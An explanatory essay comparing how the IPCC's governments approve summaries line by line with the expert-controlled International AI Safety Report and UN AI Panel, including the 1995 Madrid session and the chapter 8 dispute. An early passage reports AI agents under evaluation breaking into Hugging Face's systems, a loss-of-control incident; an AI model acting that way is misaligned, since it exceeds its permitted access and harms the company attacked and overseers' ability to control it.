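# Should Governments Negotiate the Findings of an International Scientific Panel on AI?

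## What scientific panels do and where governments come in

An international scientific panel is a group of experts who read the research on a public problem and tell governments what it shows. The best-known panel works on climate change, and since 2023 governments have set up two similar efforts for artificial intelligence. Every such body needs a rule on whether governments may change the experts' draft findings before publication.

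In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts at the United Nations, studied the breach. Its finding that September, according to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was that stopping this one incident "is no assurance" that people can reliably keep AI agents under control today. The experts also suggested that AI safety may no longer be only a question of how companies run themselves, and may now bear on collective security too. A delegate from a country with large AI companies might have asked for "limited assurance" instead, and one who wanted the UN to stay out of the subject might have asked to delete the remark about collective security. Delegates had no chance to request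 such changes because the experts have the last word on that panel's text. In a summary from the climate panel, governments would have had to agree to both statements.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and its members are countries. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments agree on each sentence of the short summary for policymakers at the front of a report, a procedure known as line-by-line approval.

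The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. They must give governments one report a year, and they published a *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva.

The governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, chairs the report. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks at its frontier and how to manage them.

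The IPCC was the obvious model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-authored, proposed an intergovernmental "Commission on Frontier AI" to build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. It listed the IPCC among similar institutions and named politicisation as one of the main challenges for such a commission. Neither of the AI bodies that followed gives governments as much control over the text as the IPCC does.

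### What an assessment is

These bodies produce scientific assessments. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" and make it public in a form useful for decisions. By "formal" they mean that an outsider can tell fairly easily who took part, what they produced and who issued it. "Public" rules out technical advice that a minister gets in private. Their definition allows for new research, but the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report both work from existing research. So here an assessment means a report in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows, for use by policymakers.

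The wording of an assessment is worth contesting because it expresses the panel's judgment. A laboratory study reports what its authors measured, and a government that dislikes the result can't edit the paper. An assessment reports what the panel concludes from many studies, some of which are weak or conflict with others. That conclusion may not appear in any of the studies, so changing "likely" to "possible" in the panel's sentence changes the finding.

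Assessments also differ from policy advice. The usual formula is "policy-relevant but not prescriptive", which means experts may describe a problem and the probable effects of different responses but leave the choice to governments. A panel could report how often a certain safeguard fails in tests and what a licensing rule would probably do about it, but it could not tell governments to adopt the rule. All three bodies follow some version of this formula. The IPCC's (1998) principles, approved in Vienna and amended several times since, require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", and Bengio and his co-authors make no specific policy recommendations.

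In practice, people disagree about where description ends and prescription begins. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* describes a dispute over the IPCC's "burning embers" diagram, first published in its 2001 report. Countries had agreed in the UN climate treaty to aim to avoid "dangerous" interference with the climate. The authors drew coloured bars to show at what level of warming various kinds of harm set in, and meant readers to decide for themselves what counted as dangerous. A reviewer for the US government objected that even implying there was enough evidence to judge danger came far too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the diagram put the onset of danger much too late. When the authors updated the chapter for the next report, a US reviewer found it so normative that it verged on the "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more closely with 2°C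 as a possible policy target.

Mahony concludes that nobody can settle once and for all what counts as prescription, and that scientists and governments have to keep negotiating it. If that is right, a ban on prescription settles little by itself, because somebody still has to decide whether a given sentence breaks it. At the IPCC, governments share that decision when they approve the summary, but in the two AI bodies the experts make it.

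### Where governments can take part

Governments can shape an assessment at several stages, not only when they approve the text. They may also create the body, set its scope, nominate or appoint its experts, fund it, comment on drafts, and receive the result. A body can be largely independent of governments at one stage and heavily dependent on them at another.

Governments can limit what a panel reports by setting its scope, as they did with the UN AI Panel. They created it in August 2025 through the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a four-page resolution that confines the panel to the non-military domain. That clause keeps military AI out of every report the experts will write, which is probably more than any line edit could remove.

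Governments also had the final say on membership. The Secretary-General ran an open call and recommended 40 names, giving "due consideration" to member states' candidates, and the Assembly then appointed them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States called the Panel a "significant overreach" and demanded a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Ukraine abstained, and its delegate expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank.

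The Panel also depends partly on governments for its money and survival. The Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to support it through voluntary contributions, on condition that these are public. The co-chairs meet with the Assembly up to twice a year to hear its views, and they present the annual report at a UN dialogue that governments attend. The experts write knowing that the Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. But the resolution contains no step at which governments approve the text.

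The International AI Safety Report has features of both a government project and an independent report. Governments asked for it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, make up much of the secretariat. The British Crown owns the copyright, and a British and an Indian minister each wrote a foreword. But the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only", the writers had "full discretion" over the content, and the chair bears ultimate responsibility for it.

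The IPCC involves governments at more stages, and does so openly. Governments nominate experts and comment on drafts, since under the IPCC's principles an intergovernmental body needs review by governments as well as by scientists. They then judge the finished text. The procedures that the IPCC (2011) revised in Kampala distinguish "acceptance" from "approval". Governments accept the long underlying report as comprehensive and balanced without negotiating its sentences, but they approve the summary line by line.

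Calling a panel "independent" therefore means little without saying at which stage and from whom. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke reports that states negotiating the UN AI Panel widely agreed on independence from big technology companies but disagreed about independence from governments. Developing countries wanted a light link for administrative guidance from governments and more say in nominating experts, while the countries of the Global North fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, so this is a participant's account. He also notes that four of the panel's 40 experts hold their main jobs at large US technology firms, so excluding governments from the drafting does not remove every outside interest.

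The argument over negotiated findings concerns approval, the stage at which a government's objection can block the text. At the comment stage, authors can read a government's comments and decline them. A panel is insulated if its experts have the final say over the wording, even if governments created it, appointed its members or sent in pages of comments. Both AI bodies are insulated in this sense.

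### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

People who study scientific panels commonly judge them by three qualities: salience, credibility and legitimacy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) introduces these with a thought experiment. When one scientist informs one decision maker, the information must be salient, meaning relevant to a question the decision maker has. If a second scientist disagrees, the decision maker has to choose whom to believe, and will listen to whichever is more credible, meaning that the work seems scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Adding a second decision maker with different interests raises the issue of legitimacy, which concerns whose interests shaped the inquiry and whether the process was fair.

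All three are perceptions, and they vary with the audience. Few ministers can check the science for themselves, so they judge credibility by who took part and whether interests could have influenced the result.

Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment has to meet a minimum standard on each of the three qualities, and that doing well on two doesn't make up for failing the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s failed on relevance. Its main audience, the parties to the biodiversity treaty, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy, because participants from developing countries began to ask why it included so few of their scientists and perspectives.

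A remedy for one weakness can cause another. Involving decision makers makes experts more likely to answer useful questions, but the science may look "tainted" by politics. Isolating the experts protects their credibility but cuts them off from the people who know what needs answering. Line-by-line approval closely fits this pattern. De Pryck observes in *Governmental Approval* that approving the summaries makes IPCC member states active participants and "creates ownership of their content". A government that helped to settle a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss that sentence later, but a sceptical reader who learns that ministries went over it may trust it less.

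Wider participation sometimes avoids this trade-off and raises all three qualities, as when scientists from poor countries bring in knowledge that a panel lacked. It also matters when decision makers get involved. In one of the cases that Cash and colleagues studied, farmers and water managers in Nebraska chose the questions for a computer model of their aquifer. They asked what would happen if the state capped pumping, or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Scientists built the model and kept their own peer review, and each side found the result usable. That suggests governments can make an assessment much more relevant by helping to set its questions, with little loss of credibility. Their involvement in the answers is harder to justify by relevance alone, and has to rest more on legitimacy.

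This framework has limits as a guide to AI panels. The original case studies covered water management, El Niño forecasts, crop research and fisheries. Modelling an aquifer in Nebraska is very different from 100-odd governments negotiating the wording of a sentence. The journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts are more likely to work when they raise all three qualities at once, but in the longer paper Cash and colleagues admit that they had found no formula for balancing them.

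### Two kinds of consensus

Both sides in the argument appeal to consensus, but they often mean different things by it. Expert consensus is broad agreement among the scientists who write an assessment or are surveyed for it, even if a few disagree. Government consensus means that no member government maintains an objection, so a delegate who dislikes a sentence but stays silent is still part of the consensus.

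Expert consensus and government consensus can each exist without the other. Nearly all the experts may agree on a finding that one government refuses to approve, or every government may accept a vague sentence that most of the experts consider too weak. The IPCC's principles ask governments to use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus on a report and, where they judge that impossible, to explain the differing views and record them on request. By contrast, the UN General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel by a vote of 117 to 2. If the Assembly had needed consensus, the objection of the United States could have held up the whole list of appointees.

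Expert consensus is evidence, though not conclusive, that a finding is true. Government consensus shows that no state was willing to keep objecting to the wording, which is useful to know before a negotiation but is weak evidence about AI systems. An insulated panel doesn't need governments to agree on its text, but its members still have to decide what to do when they disagree. The Assembly left the UN AI Panel to work that out. After the vote in February 2026, the British delegate urged the new members to "agree between themselves" how to handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure.

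## How governments approve an IPCC summary

Governments negotiate an IPCC summary over a week or two, at the end of a process that takes several years. They influence the document long before then, beginning with its table of contents.

### From the outline to the draft

A report starts with a scoping meeting, where scientists and people from governments and other interested groups draft an outline. The member governments then agree on the report's scope, outline, schedule and budget under the Appendix A procedures, as amended in Batumi (IPCC, 2013). The outline contains little more than chapter titles and bullet points, but governments already argue over its wording. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022, notes that delegations have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" or "Nationally Determined Contributions", the official name for countries' climate pledges.

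A bureau of elected experts then chooses the authors from lists that governments and observer organisations supply, and from other scientists whose work it knows. The authors write the chapters on their own. They send a first draft to expert reviewers, and governments receive a copy for information only. Experts and governments then receive the second draft, along with the first draft of the summary, and have at least eight weeks to comment. Each government must send one integrated set of comments. After another revision, governments comment in writing once more, on the summary alone. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can look up what a ministry requested in writing.

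The IPCC divides its work among three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it. Each group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting its summary. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how they usually assemble a team with two authors from each chapter, looking for people who can explain the findings to diplomats. In the two most recent assessments, 34% of these drafting authors came from the United States, Germany or the United Kingdom. Developing countries have used the approval session to contest how such teams framed the problem.

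The authors also learn from the written comments which statements governments are likely to fight over. Some authors keep those statements and prepare to defend them, but De Pryck observes that the comments can lead others to censor themselves. It is hard to know how often that happens, because the drafts don't show what an author decided not to write.

### A sentence in the plenary

The approval session usually lasts a week. In 2021 the working group on physical science met online, and about 300 delegates spent eleven days on the summary, according to *IPCC Assessment of Climate Change Science Finds Many Changes Are Irreversible* by IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. In an ordinary session, delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing authors and bureau members on a podium, and amend the draft on screen with tracked changes.

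The chair opens one sentence at a time for discussion. If nobody asks to speak, the sentence is agreed. If a delegate objects, the authors explain what they meant or suggest another wording that fits the chapter. Delegates may argue that a sentence is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced, irrelevant to policy or too prescriptive. De Pryck judges that most of their comments make the summary clearer, although some are plainly political.

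When a few delegations remain unhappy, the chair can send them into a "huddle" with the authors, an informal conversation at the back of the hall or in a corridor. When many do, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal parallel meeting in its own room that can last for days. Two government delegates chair it, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Any wording a huddle or contact group produces still needs the plenary's agreement.

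Contact groups multiply towards the end of the week, and sessions often run late. Hughes quotes a description of the 1990 meeting on the IPCC's first synthesis report, which finished at four in the morning, a day behind schedule, with most delegates gathered at the front, shouting at each other. When the IPCC reviewed its procedures in 2011, members agreed that contact groups should start sooner but left the matter to the chairs. They also rejected a proposal that the plenary approve the press release, so governments negotiate every sentence of the summary but not the announcement through which many journalists first learn of it.

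### Levels of endorsement, and what happens without consensus

Appendix A provides for a third level of endorsement, called adoption, which falls between approval of the summary and acceptance of the chapters. Governments adopt a text section by section, at most about a page at a time. They use adoption for the longer part of a synthesis report, which runs to 30–50 pages and combines the findings of the working groups. A report that governments have only accepted must carry a notice on its cover that they have "not approved in detail" its contents. A working group approves its own summary, which the full IPCC then has to accept but cannot change, since every government was free to attend the working group's session.

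Under the IPCC's principles, governments that can't reach consensus explain their differing views and can have them recorded. Scientific disagreements go into the scientific document, where appropriate, and disagreements about policy or procedure go into the report of the meeting. The World Meteorological Organization's rules settle procedural questions, but the principles include no vote on findings. They also don't specify which wording stands when a disagreement persists.

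In *Madrid 1995*, a short account of one such session, the historian Weart writes that any delegate could veto anything. The written rule entitles a lone objector only to an explanation and a record, but in practice chairs keep looking for words that nobody will oppose, so an objector who holds out has something close to a veto. De Pryck found that delegates who want their dissent recorded usually ask for a reservation in the minutes, because they don't like to see their country named in a summary. After governments approved the special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had it recorded in the minutes that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings.

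### What delegates can change and authors can refuse

Delegates can soften a verb, add a caveat or a finding from the chapters, reorder points, or move one into a footnote. They can also agree to delete a passage, as they did in Berlin in 2014 with disputed material on emissions. They are not supposed to add anything that contradicts the chapters, because approval means that the summary is consistent with the full report.

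The authors on the podium judge whether a change passes that test. In a factsheet on its procedures, the IPCC (2024) says their participation ensures that changes are "scientifically robust". The Quaker United Nations Office, which observed the approval of the 2023 synthesis report, says authors can refuse suggestions that mislead or compromise the science. Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written* describes this power as a veto over any text the authors consider inaccurate.

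Appendix A, however, provides only that the coordinating lead authors, who run the chapter teams, "should be consulted" to make sure that the summary matches the report. The veto is therefore mostly a convention. It holds because, as De Pryck notes, the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments changed a statement without the authors' consent. Authors can also threaten to resign. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the report the IPCC completed in 2014, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from its synthesis. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

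Short of such threats, the authors can refuse a false sentence but have no equivalent right to insist that a finding stay in. If every government agrees to drop a finding, the summary still doesn't contradict the chapters. Vague wording is also hard for the authors to resist, because a vaguer version of a true sentence is usually still true. The procedure is therefore probably much better at preventing errors than at preserving uncomfortable findings.

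### Madrid, 1995

On 27–29 November 1995, the IPCC's working group on physical science met in Madrid to approve the summary of its part of the second assessment. Several people who attended have described the session, and they disagree about how well it went.

The hardest question was whether scientists could yet see a human effect on the climate. In 1990 the IPCC had thought that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. Researchers had since added sulphate aerosols to models that had previously included only greenhouse gases. These particles come from burning coal and oil, and they cool parts of the planet. With aerosols included, the pattern of warming in the models matched the observed pattern much better. Chapter 8 of the full report assessed this evidence. It distinguished detection, showing that a change is unusual compared with natural variability, from attribution,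 showing what caused it.

Houghton, the British scientist who co-chaired the meeting, published his recollections in *Nature* in 2008. He counted 177 delegates from 96 countries, 28 scientists representing the chapters and 14 people from non-governmental organisations. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led a small group of delegations that wanted weaker statements and more emphasis on uncertainty. They worked closely with the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group backed by energy companies. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, add that Saudi delegates often objected soon after the Coalition's representative passed them notes. Schneider attended the meeting as one of the scientists.

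One dispute was over a sentence about studies of warming patterns that began "More convincing evidence". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted "Some preliminary evidence", citing the draft of chapter 8, which had used the word "preliminary" about such studies. After an hour and a half in which every other speaker opposed them, the meeting settled on "More convincing recent evidence", with a footnote recording the two countries' dissent under the rule for failed consensus. By Houghton's account, they later asked for the footnote to be withdrawn. It does not appear in the final summary.

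The other disputed sentence was the main finding. In Houghton's account, the draft read: "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate." Saudi Arabia thought "balance of evidence" was far too strong. Delegates tried out alternatives for well over an hour: the weight or preponderance of evidence might point to or indicate an appreciable, detectable or measurable influence. Very late in the meeting, the British delegate suggested replacing "appreciable" with "discernible", and the room applauded. The agreed sentence was: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." In Weart's account, the delegate mentioned "discernible" to Bert Bolin, the IPCC chair, and Bolin proposed it. Weart also treats "balance" as a concession to the Saudis, whereas Houghton remembers it as part of the draft they objected to.

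An "appreciable" influence sounds fairly large, while a "discernible" one only has to be large enough to detect. The change weakened the sentence but probably made it more accurate. The same paragraph began with the caveat that scientists had a limited ability to quantify the human influence, and Edwards and Schneider estimate that such caveats took up three-quarters of the paragraph.

Some delegates changed their minds. A Kenyan delegate had proposed dropping chapter 8 from the report. The chair sent the objectors to a drafting group with about half a dozen of the chapter's authors, and the Kenyan, who had scientific training, spent much of the day there asking Schneider about models and statistical tests. The Saudis had led the opposition but sent nobody to the group. When they objected again in plenary, the Kenyan replied that he had managed to attend despite being a delegation of one,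 and that the chapter now satisfied him. According to Edwards and Schneider, his reply stopped what had looked like a growing revolt among oil exporters and developing countries.

Trenberth's *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary* gives a much angrier account. He was a lead author and thought the drafts were in fairly good shape before the meeting. Even when countries favoured a wording by 93 to 2, he writes, the chair kept looking for language that would satisfy everyone. The interpreters left at about 8 p.m. on the last day, roughly a third of the delegates followed because they could no longer take part, and by the end only about 30% of the countries remained. Trenberth complains that in the final hours "all of the wording was that of the Saudies". He had wanted a section heading to say that aerosols "tend to mask global warming", but the meeting chose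 "tend to produce negative radiative forcings", which he considered true but empty. He asked aloud whether the authors could dissociate themselves from the summary.

Houghton remembered making "no unsatisfactory compromises" and thought the final text better than the draft. He was defending a meeting he had chaired, and Trenberth was writing about one where he had lost several arguments. Trenberth must be exaggerating about the wording, since the Saudis didn't want the "discernible" sentence at all. But his heading shows the kind of vagueness that authors find hard to refuse, and his account of the empty seats suggests that fewer delegates can be present for an agreement at midnight than the attendance list implies.

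### Changing the chapters to fit

The meeting in Madrid also led to changes in chapter 8. Beforehand, the US government had pointed to inconsistencies in the chapter and asked that the authors not finalise it until after the discussion. The delegates accepted the chapter on the understanding that the authors would revise it. Ben Santer, the chapter's convening lead author, told the AIP's magazine *Physics Today* that he spent two days in an English hotel room going through the comments and rewriting. He finished before the full IPCC met in Rome that December.

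The following spring the Global Climate Coalition (1996) circulated a paper accusing the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". Seitz (1996), a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, brought the charge to a wide audience with *A Major Deception on Global Warming* in the *Wall Street Journal*. He wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process", and that more than 15 sections of chapter 8 had been changed or deleted after scientists had accepted the chapter. One deleted sentence had stated that no study to date had "positively attributed all or part" of the observed change to human causes.

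Santer and 40 other scientists replied in a letter reprinted in *An open letter to Ben Santer* (American Meteorological Society and UCAR, 1996). They argued that IPCC procedures required authors to respond to comments from governments and reviewers, including comments made in Madrid, and that the chapter's conclusion had not changed. The October draft already contained the sentence "Taken together, these results point towards a human influence on climate", and about a fifth of the published chapter dealt with uncertainties.

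*Revisions to Chapter 8*, an email from Santer (1996) to his fellow authors, explains specific edits. He had cut a concluding summary because no other chapter had both that and an executive summary, and he had moved about half of its content elsewhere. Another edit concerned when scientists would detect human-induced change and attribute it unambiguously. The draft had answered "We do not know". The published version reported that some scientists thought uncertainty ruled out any answer, that others claimed to have detected a change already, and that few would argue for unambiguous attribution. Santer wrote that the old wording had conflated detection and attribution. His explanation is plausible, and the new passage gives more information, but a reader looking for doubt would have found the old one more striking.

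Both sides had overstated their case on the rules. Edwards and Schneider found that the procedures of the time neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after acceptance. They sided firmly with Santer and noted that no member government had ever supported the complaint, but they thought the IPCC needed a clear point at which a chapter became final. They also quoted an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed most of the Coalition's case as political but conceded that the revisions might have produced "a subtle shift" in favour of the report's conclusions.

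The most lasting objection came from S. Fred Singer, a prominent critic of the IPCC. *Nature* had reported officials as saying that one reason for the edits was to make the text match the summary. In a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, Singer asked whether the summary shouldn't conform to the scientific report instead. His question matters for any panel with an approval procedure, because the rule that governments may not contradict the chapters is weaker if authors can rewrite a chapter to match what governments have approved.

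Appendix A now explicitly limits the changes authors may make after acceptance to minor editorial ones and those "necessary to ensure consistency" with the summary. Authors must list the consistency changes in writing for the full IPCC when it is asked to accept the summary. The IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2021) is one such list, dated the last day of the eleven-day session. Most of the changes are small. In one chapter "obscure or intensify" became "mask or enhance", and in another the authors replaced "global climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean and land", the phrase in the approved summary.

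A few edits did change how much a reader learns. Two chapters compared the new estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C with the range in an earlier IPCC report. The drafts put the new estimate "about 10 years earlier than the midpoint" of that range. The final versions put it "in the early part" and add a sentence explaining that the two reports' estimates were close when based on similar scenarios. The added sentence makes the comparison fairer, but readers no longer get the 10-year figure. Anyone can now find such a change in the list, whereas in 1996 the Coalition had to compare the October draft with the published chapter.

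## How the two international AI assessments are written

Experts settle the wording of both AI assessments, and neither has an approval session. The International AI Safety Report has a written procedure that gives its chair the final decision on the text. The UN AI Panel works under a resolution that governments negotiated for seven months, but the resolution contains no rule on how the panel's 40 experts should agree on a text.

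### The Safety Report and its chair

The British government commissioned the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report. It announced the project at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and chose Yoshua Bengio as chair, according to its official notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and the second edition in February 2026.

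In early 2024 the UK government announced the report's guiding principles, which it said drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. But the accompanying procedures for control of the text are nearly the opposite of the IPCC's. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version".

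Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each nation present at Bletchley could nominate one member, and so could the UN. Bengio chairs the advisory panel, which meets at least twice for each report, and its members comment on drafts. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits.

If the nominees disagree, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The chair's wording is therefore the default when the nominees can't agree. The IPCC's rules include no default, which is why two governments could hold up a sentence in Madrid for so long. A nominee who objected as stubbornly to a sentence in the Safety Report couldn't block it.

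Under the other principles, reports should state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and make no policy recommendations. The process should be open, except where government confidentiality or security classification applies. That exception could matter for a report that covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, since some of the best evidence may be secret.

These procedures cover only the interim and final versions of the first report. The British government meant to review them before any further edition, but the only change listed on its notice since February 2024 is an updated list of advisory panel members in July 2025. The 2024 text is still the best guide to how the chair would settle a dispute today. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 arrangement slightly differently, saying that the writing team "jointly" had full discretion under the chair's leadership.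 This may mean that control is now more shared, or it may just be a more collegial description of the same arrangement.

The second edition went through several rounds of comment. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to the government nominees, a group of senior academic advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate". So a nominee of the Chinese government and an employee of OpenAI had much the same power over a sentence, since either could criticise it but the writers decided how to respond.

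Bengio and his team also narrowed the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, but the 2026 edition keeps to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains in his foreword that they made the change after extensive consultation, partly so that the report would complement the UN AI Panel's work. Some governments probably care more about the dropped topics than the remaining ones. At the IPCC, governments would have had to agree to the new outline.

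### Who backs the Safety Report

The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The list includes China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine but not the United States, whose Department of Commerce appeared in the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that the US government commented on drafts of the 2026 report and then declined to put its name to the final version. It is unclear whether American officials disliked the content or the government was withdrawing from international efforts in general, as it had from the World Health Organization that January.

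A government in that position at the IPCC could have delayed approval of the summary. The US refusal took away some of this report's political weight, because most leading AI companies are American, but it gave the US government no power over the text.

A government that backs the report by nominating a panel member doesn't thereby endorse the findings. According to a disclaimer in the report, they don't necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, or even of the chair. The nominees are a mixed group that includes Canada's chief science adviser and a computer science professor from the University of São Paulo, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of members, as updated in July 2025. Outside the drafting, the nominees are also meant to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, according to the same list. That may create a little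 of the ownership that IPCC approval creates, although it is easier to promote a text you negotiated than one you only commented on.

The arrangement depends heavily on one person and one government. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence, and readers who find him too alarmed will see that nobody in the procedure can overrule him. Britain supplies much of the secretariat and owns the copyright, so the report would probably need a new host if a future British government lost interest.

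### Negotiating the UN AI Panel

In September 2024, governments agreed to create the UN AI Panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, but left the panel's design for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which opened in January 2025. In February they circulated the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which collected points from the first consultations without necessarily proposing any wording.

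Delegates spent most of their formal meetings on the first two drafts. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of the "zero draft" of 19 March, three of the first revision of 15 May, and one informal consultation on the second revision of 4 June. Over those eleven weeks, the proposed design changed from a two-tier panel to one that reported to a new body of governments, and then to one with hardly any formal ties to governments after its appointment.

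*Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, describes the two tiers. The Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 people to choose the research areas, set up working groups and oversee everything the panel published. The General Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to that work. Members of both would have served in a personal capacity. The members elected by governments would have outnumbered the Secretary-General's experts by two to one, but would have worked under their direction. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the design as small and agile enough to keep up with the technology.

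The first revision merged the two committees into one panel of 40 and gave governments two new ways to influence it. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would choose the experts. The Secretary-General would appoint half of that committee, and governments would nominate and elect the other half through a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary body of the General Assembly. The Plenary would meet twice a year to hear about the panel's progress, discuss its work and "provide input".

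The Plenary was the closest the negotiation came to the IPCC's structure, in which member governments meet regularly to supervise the scientists. But CADE's summary of the draft mentions discussion and input, not approval of the panel's reports. The main dispute in 2025 seems to have been whether governments should have a standing channel to the experts at all, which would give them a much smaller role than approving reports line by line.

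The second revision removed both new bodies. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the Secretary-General would now run an open call and recommend a closed list of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. An annual conversation with the Assembly replaced the twice-yearly reports to the Plenary. The draft also specified for the first time that the panel's report should be non-prescriptive, and listed independence among the principles for the panel's work.

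The change fits the split Oweke describes between developing countries, which wanted a light link to governments and more say in nominations, and the Global North, which opposed any such link. He doesn't tie these positions to particular drafts, but the Plenary looks like a stronger version of the link developing countries wanted, and its removal seems to favor the North's position.

Governments regained a little influence over the summer. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the draft of 24 June raised the maximum number of updates to the Assembly to two a year. The resolution the Assembly adopted in August also contains two membership provisions that were not in the fourth revision of 17 July. One asks the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to member states' nominees, and the other allows no more than two experts of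 the same nationality. The clause on nominees gave developing countries part of what Oweke says they had asked for, although every other government can use it too.

The UN General Assembly resolution's exclusion of military AI grew broader between the second and fourth revisions. The second revision used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact. The third applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the fourth extended it to "the activities of the Panel", wording that the final text kept. A narrower clause might have let the experts discuss military uses on their own initiative, but the final wording makes that very hard to justify.

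### What resolution 79/325 leaves open

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution requires the Panel to issue one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year. The Panel can add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Members must disclose conflicts of interest before appointment and throughout their term, and UN employees can't serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

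The resolution includes no approval step, no government review of drafts, no voting rule for the experts, no definition of consensus and no procedure for recording dissent. The experts' only formal duties towards governments are to give the Assembly those updates and to present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN meeting that the same resolution created. The Assembly can give the co-chairs its views, but the Panel doesn't have to act on them.

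Oweke attributes the gaps to expediency. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so they adopted a vague text. At the IPCC and at IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of member governments sets the rules of procedure. The UN AI Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules. Oweke points out that most of the 40 members have little experience of UN politics or procedure.

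The resolution's vagueness gives the experts some protection, because no clause entitles a government to see a draft. But the resolution doesn't forbid government review either. The assurance that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" comes from the UN's *FAQ* about the Panel and from its press material, so it would be easier to withdraw than a rule in the resolution.

Resolution 79/325 requires only a "summary report", whereas scientists drafting an IPCC summary can cite the chapters behind it. If governments ever gained the right to approve the AI panel's report, its experts would have no accepted underlying report to cite in defense of a sentence, unless they had written one anyway. The negotiators may not have intended this.

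### Choosing the 40 members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the candidates were independently reviewed by three UN bodies: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, the most the resolution allows.

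The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts on 12 February 2026. It had adopted the founding resolution without a vote, so governments first had to take sides on any part of the project when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. They voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine objected to one expert but abstained on the whole list, and he joined the panel with the others.

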